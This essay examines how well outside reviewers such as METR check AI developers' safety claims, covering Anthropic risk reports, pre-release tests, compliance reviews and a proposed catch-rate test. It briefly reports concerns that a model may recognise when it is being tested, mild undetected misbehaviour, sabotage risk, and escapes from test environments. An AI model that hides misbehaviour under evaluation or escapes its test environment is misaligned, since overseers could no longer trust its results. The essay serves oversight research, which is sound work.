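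Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6could, with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest option was "<50% chance", so someone who thought it 45 per cent likely would have appeared to rule it out. Five people first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question.

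Following up only on the alarming answers can correct false alarms but not false reassurance. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by also questioning a few of the employees who gave the reassuring answer. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees it did question, though METR saw only summaries of those conversations.

METR objected to the sentence about the survey and expected Anthropic to correct it, so METR dropped one significant and one minor issue from its updated review. METR (2026) published both versions and recommended the original, which lets readers see what the company submitted before the correction. On the grading scale, this revision concerns evidence because it made a safety document more accurate without changing what the model could do or who could use it.

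Other objections were resolved privately. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for anything that might reward a model for seeking power, but the scan failed on 4 per cent of them. After the company explained how its staff had checked these by hand, METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor. The downgrade may well be right, but readers of Anthropic's report can't check it.

METR's main objection to the sabotage report was that Opus 4.6 might recognise when someone was testing it. That creates the same difficulty as a reviewer who can spot planted defects. METR also knew of mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had not caught. It accepted the overall conclusion partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident (METR, 2026).

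That evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. The review of automated R&D ran from 6 March to 27 April, when Opus 4.6 was already in public use. Both reviews were therefore re-checks that could not have stopped the release. A few weeks without incident are also weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

METR had very different access to two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

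METR also saw extensive private data for the section on automated R&D. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company can judge the overall risk correctly and still fail to notice that its models have crossed such a threshold, so an evaluator should record the two judgements separately.

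The greater access came with heavier redaction, so the public has to take more of the reviewers' findings on trust. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), part of the same project, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the removal and listed what it could not discuss.

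Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges is right about authority, since none of these reviews gave METR the power to stop a model.

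The evidence on independence is mixed. A captured reviewer would be unlikely to publish that the company's evidence was inadequate. But METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in the sabotage review and in both reviews of automated R&D. Those agreements don't prove METR was lenient, since all the models may have posed little risk.

Comparing companies could help show whether a reviewer's ties to one of them influence its judgement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside these companies. If METR were influenced by ties to one company, it would probably grade that company more generously than the others on similar evidence. A second reviewer could check this by regrading the evidence with the names removed.

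### Testing before release

Outside tests before release are usually shorter than these reviews and seldom end in a verdict. METR's tests of three Claude Mythos models show how the terms changed in 2026. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and received a little extra information from Anthropic. It could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tasks. The results were consistent with the usual pace of improvement, but tasks that can't set an upper limit are poor at distinguishing a model improving at that pace from a much stronger one.

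METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, with the model's reasoning visible. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a staff member available for an interview. This was far more than METR had in June. But most of the evidence came from Anthropic, so any result the company had mismeasured or left out could mislead METR.

METR did this work unpaid. It wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could then edit, and METR approved the final text. Being unpaid gives METR one less reason to please Anthropic, though it still depends on the company for access to the next model. If the first draft were kept, a third party could compare it with the published version to see whether the editing had softened any findings.

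The terms were the same for Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) recorded its observations on 23 September and published them 47 days later, on 9 November. It judged the model substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. These findings concern ability, so a company could release the model or hold it back without contradicting METR.

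An evaluator would need a list of what the testers asked for and what the company then did to find out whether such tests affect releases. Tests by the British and American government institutes have found real problems that developers then fixed, but nobody can calculate what share of serious problems the institutes catch without knowing how many they missed.

OpenAI's embedded assessments are meant to give outsiders a closer view. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four participants: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. It also sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Transluce's list of declined requests will be a better measure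 of access than Altman's promise or NPR's report.

### Compliance reviews and the law

Most of the reviews above assess whether a model is safe. Homewood and colleagues propose *compliance reviews*, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. They distinguish these from *adequacy reviews*, which assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk.

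They describe three levels of ambition for a compliance review. The table gives the lowest and the highest.

| | Minimalist | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and domain experts |
| Evidence | How the company plans to govern itself | Also its procedures, daily practice and technical systems |
| Published | That a review took place | A summary report |
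| If the company does not comply | No delay | Delay to certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would give the public almost no evidence. A company that had agreed to announce every review would make the same announcement whether or not it had complied, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. Many readers would still find the announcement reassuring.

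More thorough reviews carry their own risks. Homewood and colleagues cite 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. Employees may also censor themselves in front of a reviewer, although some tell reviewers about problems they have kept from their managers. Restricting and logging reviewers' access would reduce the security risk, but a company could use the same restrictions to hide a breach. The reviewer should therefore publish how many access requests the company refused.

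By May 2025, 12 companies had published safety frameworks, and two of them, Anthropic and the technology company G42, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. In a September 2026 essay that Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He described their role as verifying whether the company kept its safety commitments, reporting, and helping to assess alignment. This is close to the comprehensive model on evidence, but the passage doesn't mention a power to delay anything.

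Neither California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act nor the EU's AI Act requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, so there is no official pass rate to examine. California's act, as signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The EU's act, as adopted, allows the European Commission to demand information and order a model off the market. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how OpenAI's practices align with California's act and the code of practice under the EU's act.

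These duties may still produce useful records. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework counts a risk as systemic if one incident could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Under the EU rules, OpenAI reviews its report on a model at least every six months. Each review would be a convenient time for an outsider to re-check the original approval.

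### The missing evidence and a cheap test

The public record contains something under most of the six headings, but seldom enough to estimate a miss rate.

| Evidence | On record | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals | OpenAI scrapped a release in September; Anthropic withheld Model 2 | Every model proposed, and the reason for each withdrawal |
| Revisions | Limits on Astra; METR's objection to the survey result | Drafts and letters showing who asked for each change |
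| Blind tests | None in the reviews described above | Safety documents with known defects |
| Re-checks | Reviews by METR and of Google DeepMind's safety case | Approvals chosen at random and judged on what was known at the time |
| Later outcomes | Escapes from test environments and the Hugging Face attack | The number of approved runs and how closely anyone watched them |
| Incentives | Stock market listings, competition and staff fears | What happened to people who objected |

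The minimum disclosure proposed earlier (the outcome of every case and an independent re-check) would fill several of these gaps. But the companies would have to be willing to publish it, and a full re-check can take months of expert time.

An easier test would use existing work. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, and the company gave METR a draft of that review. If METR instead wrote down its objections before seeing the internal review, comparing the two teams' lists would give a rough catch rate for each.

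Suppose the internal team finds 12 real faults and METR finds 15, with 6 in common. METR has then found half of the faults on the internal list. If the two teams worked independently and every fault was equally easy to find, METR's 15 would also be about half of all the faults, so there would be about 30 in total. The teams found 21 between them, so about 9 would remain undiscovered.

The estimate would be rough. With 6 out of 12, METR's catch rate could be anywhere from about 21 to 79 per cent. The estimate would probably also be too high, because both teams are likely to notice the obvious faults, and neither can find problems in material it never received. But the test needs no deception or extra access, and results from several reports could be combined. A rate near 20 per cent would be a reason to distrust the next clean review.

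This would measure how well reviewers find faults, but not whether anyone would hold back a model because of them. To test that, a company could list the results that would rule out a release and give the list to an outside assessor before the decisive tests. METR had already complained that Anthropic's report made few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. If a model later produced one of the listed results and the company released it anyway, the assessor could ask whether the company had changed its safeguards or only its standard.
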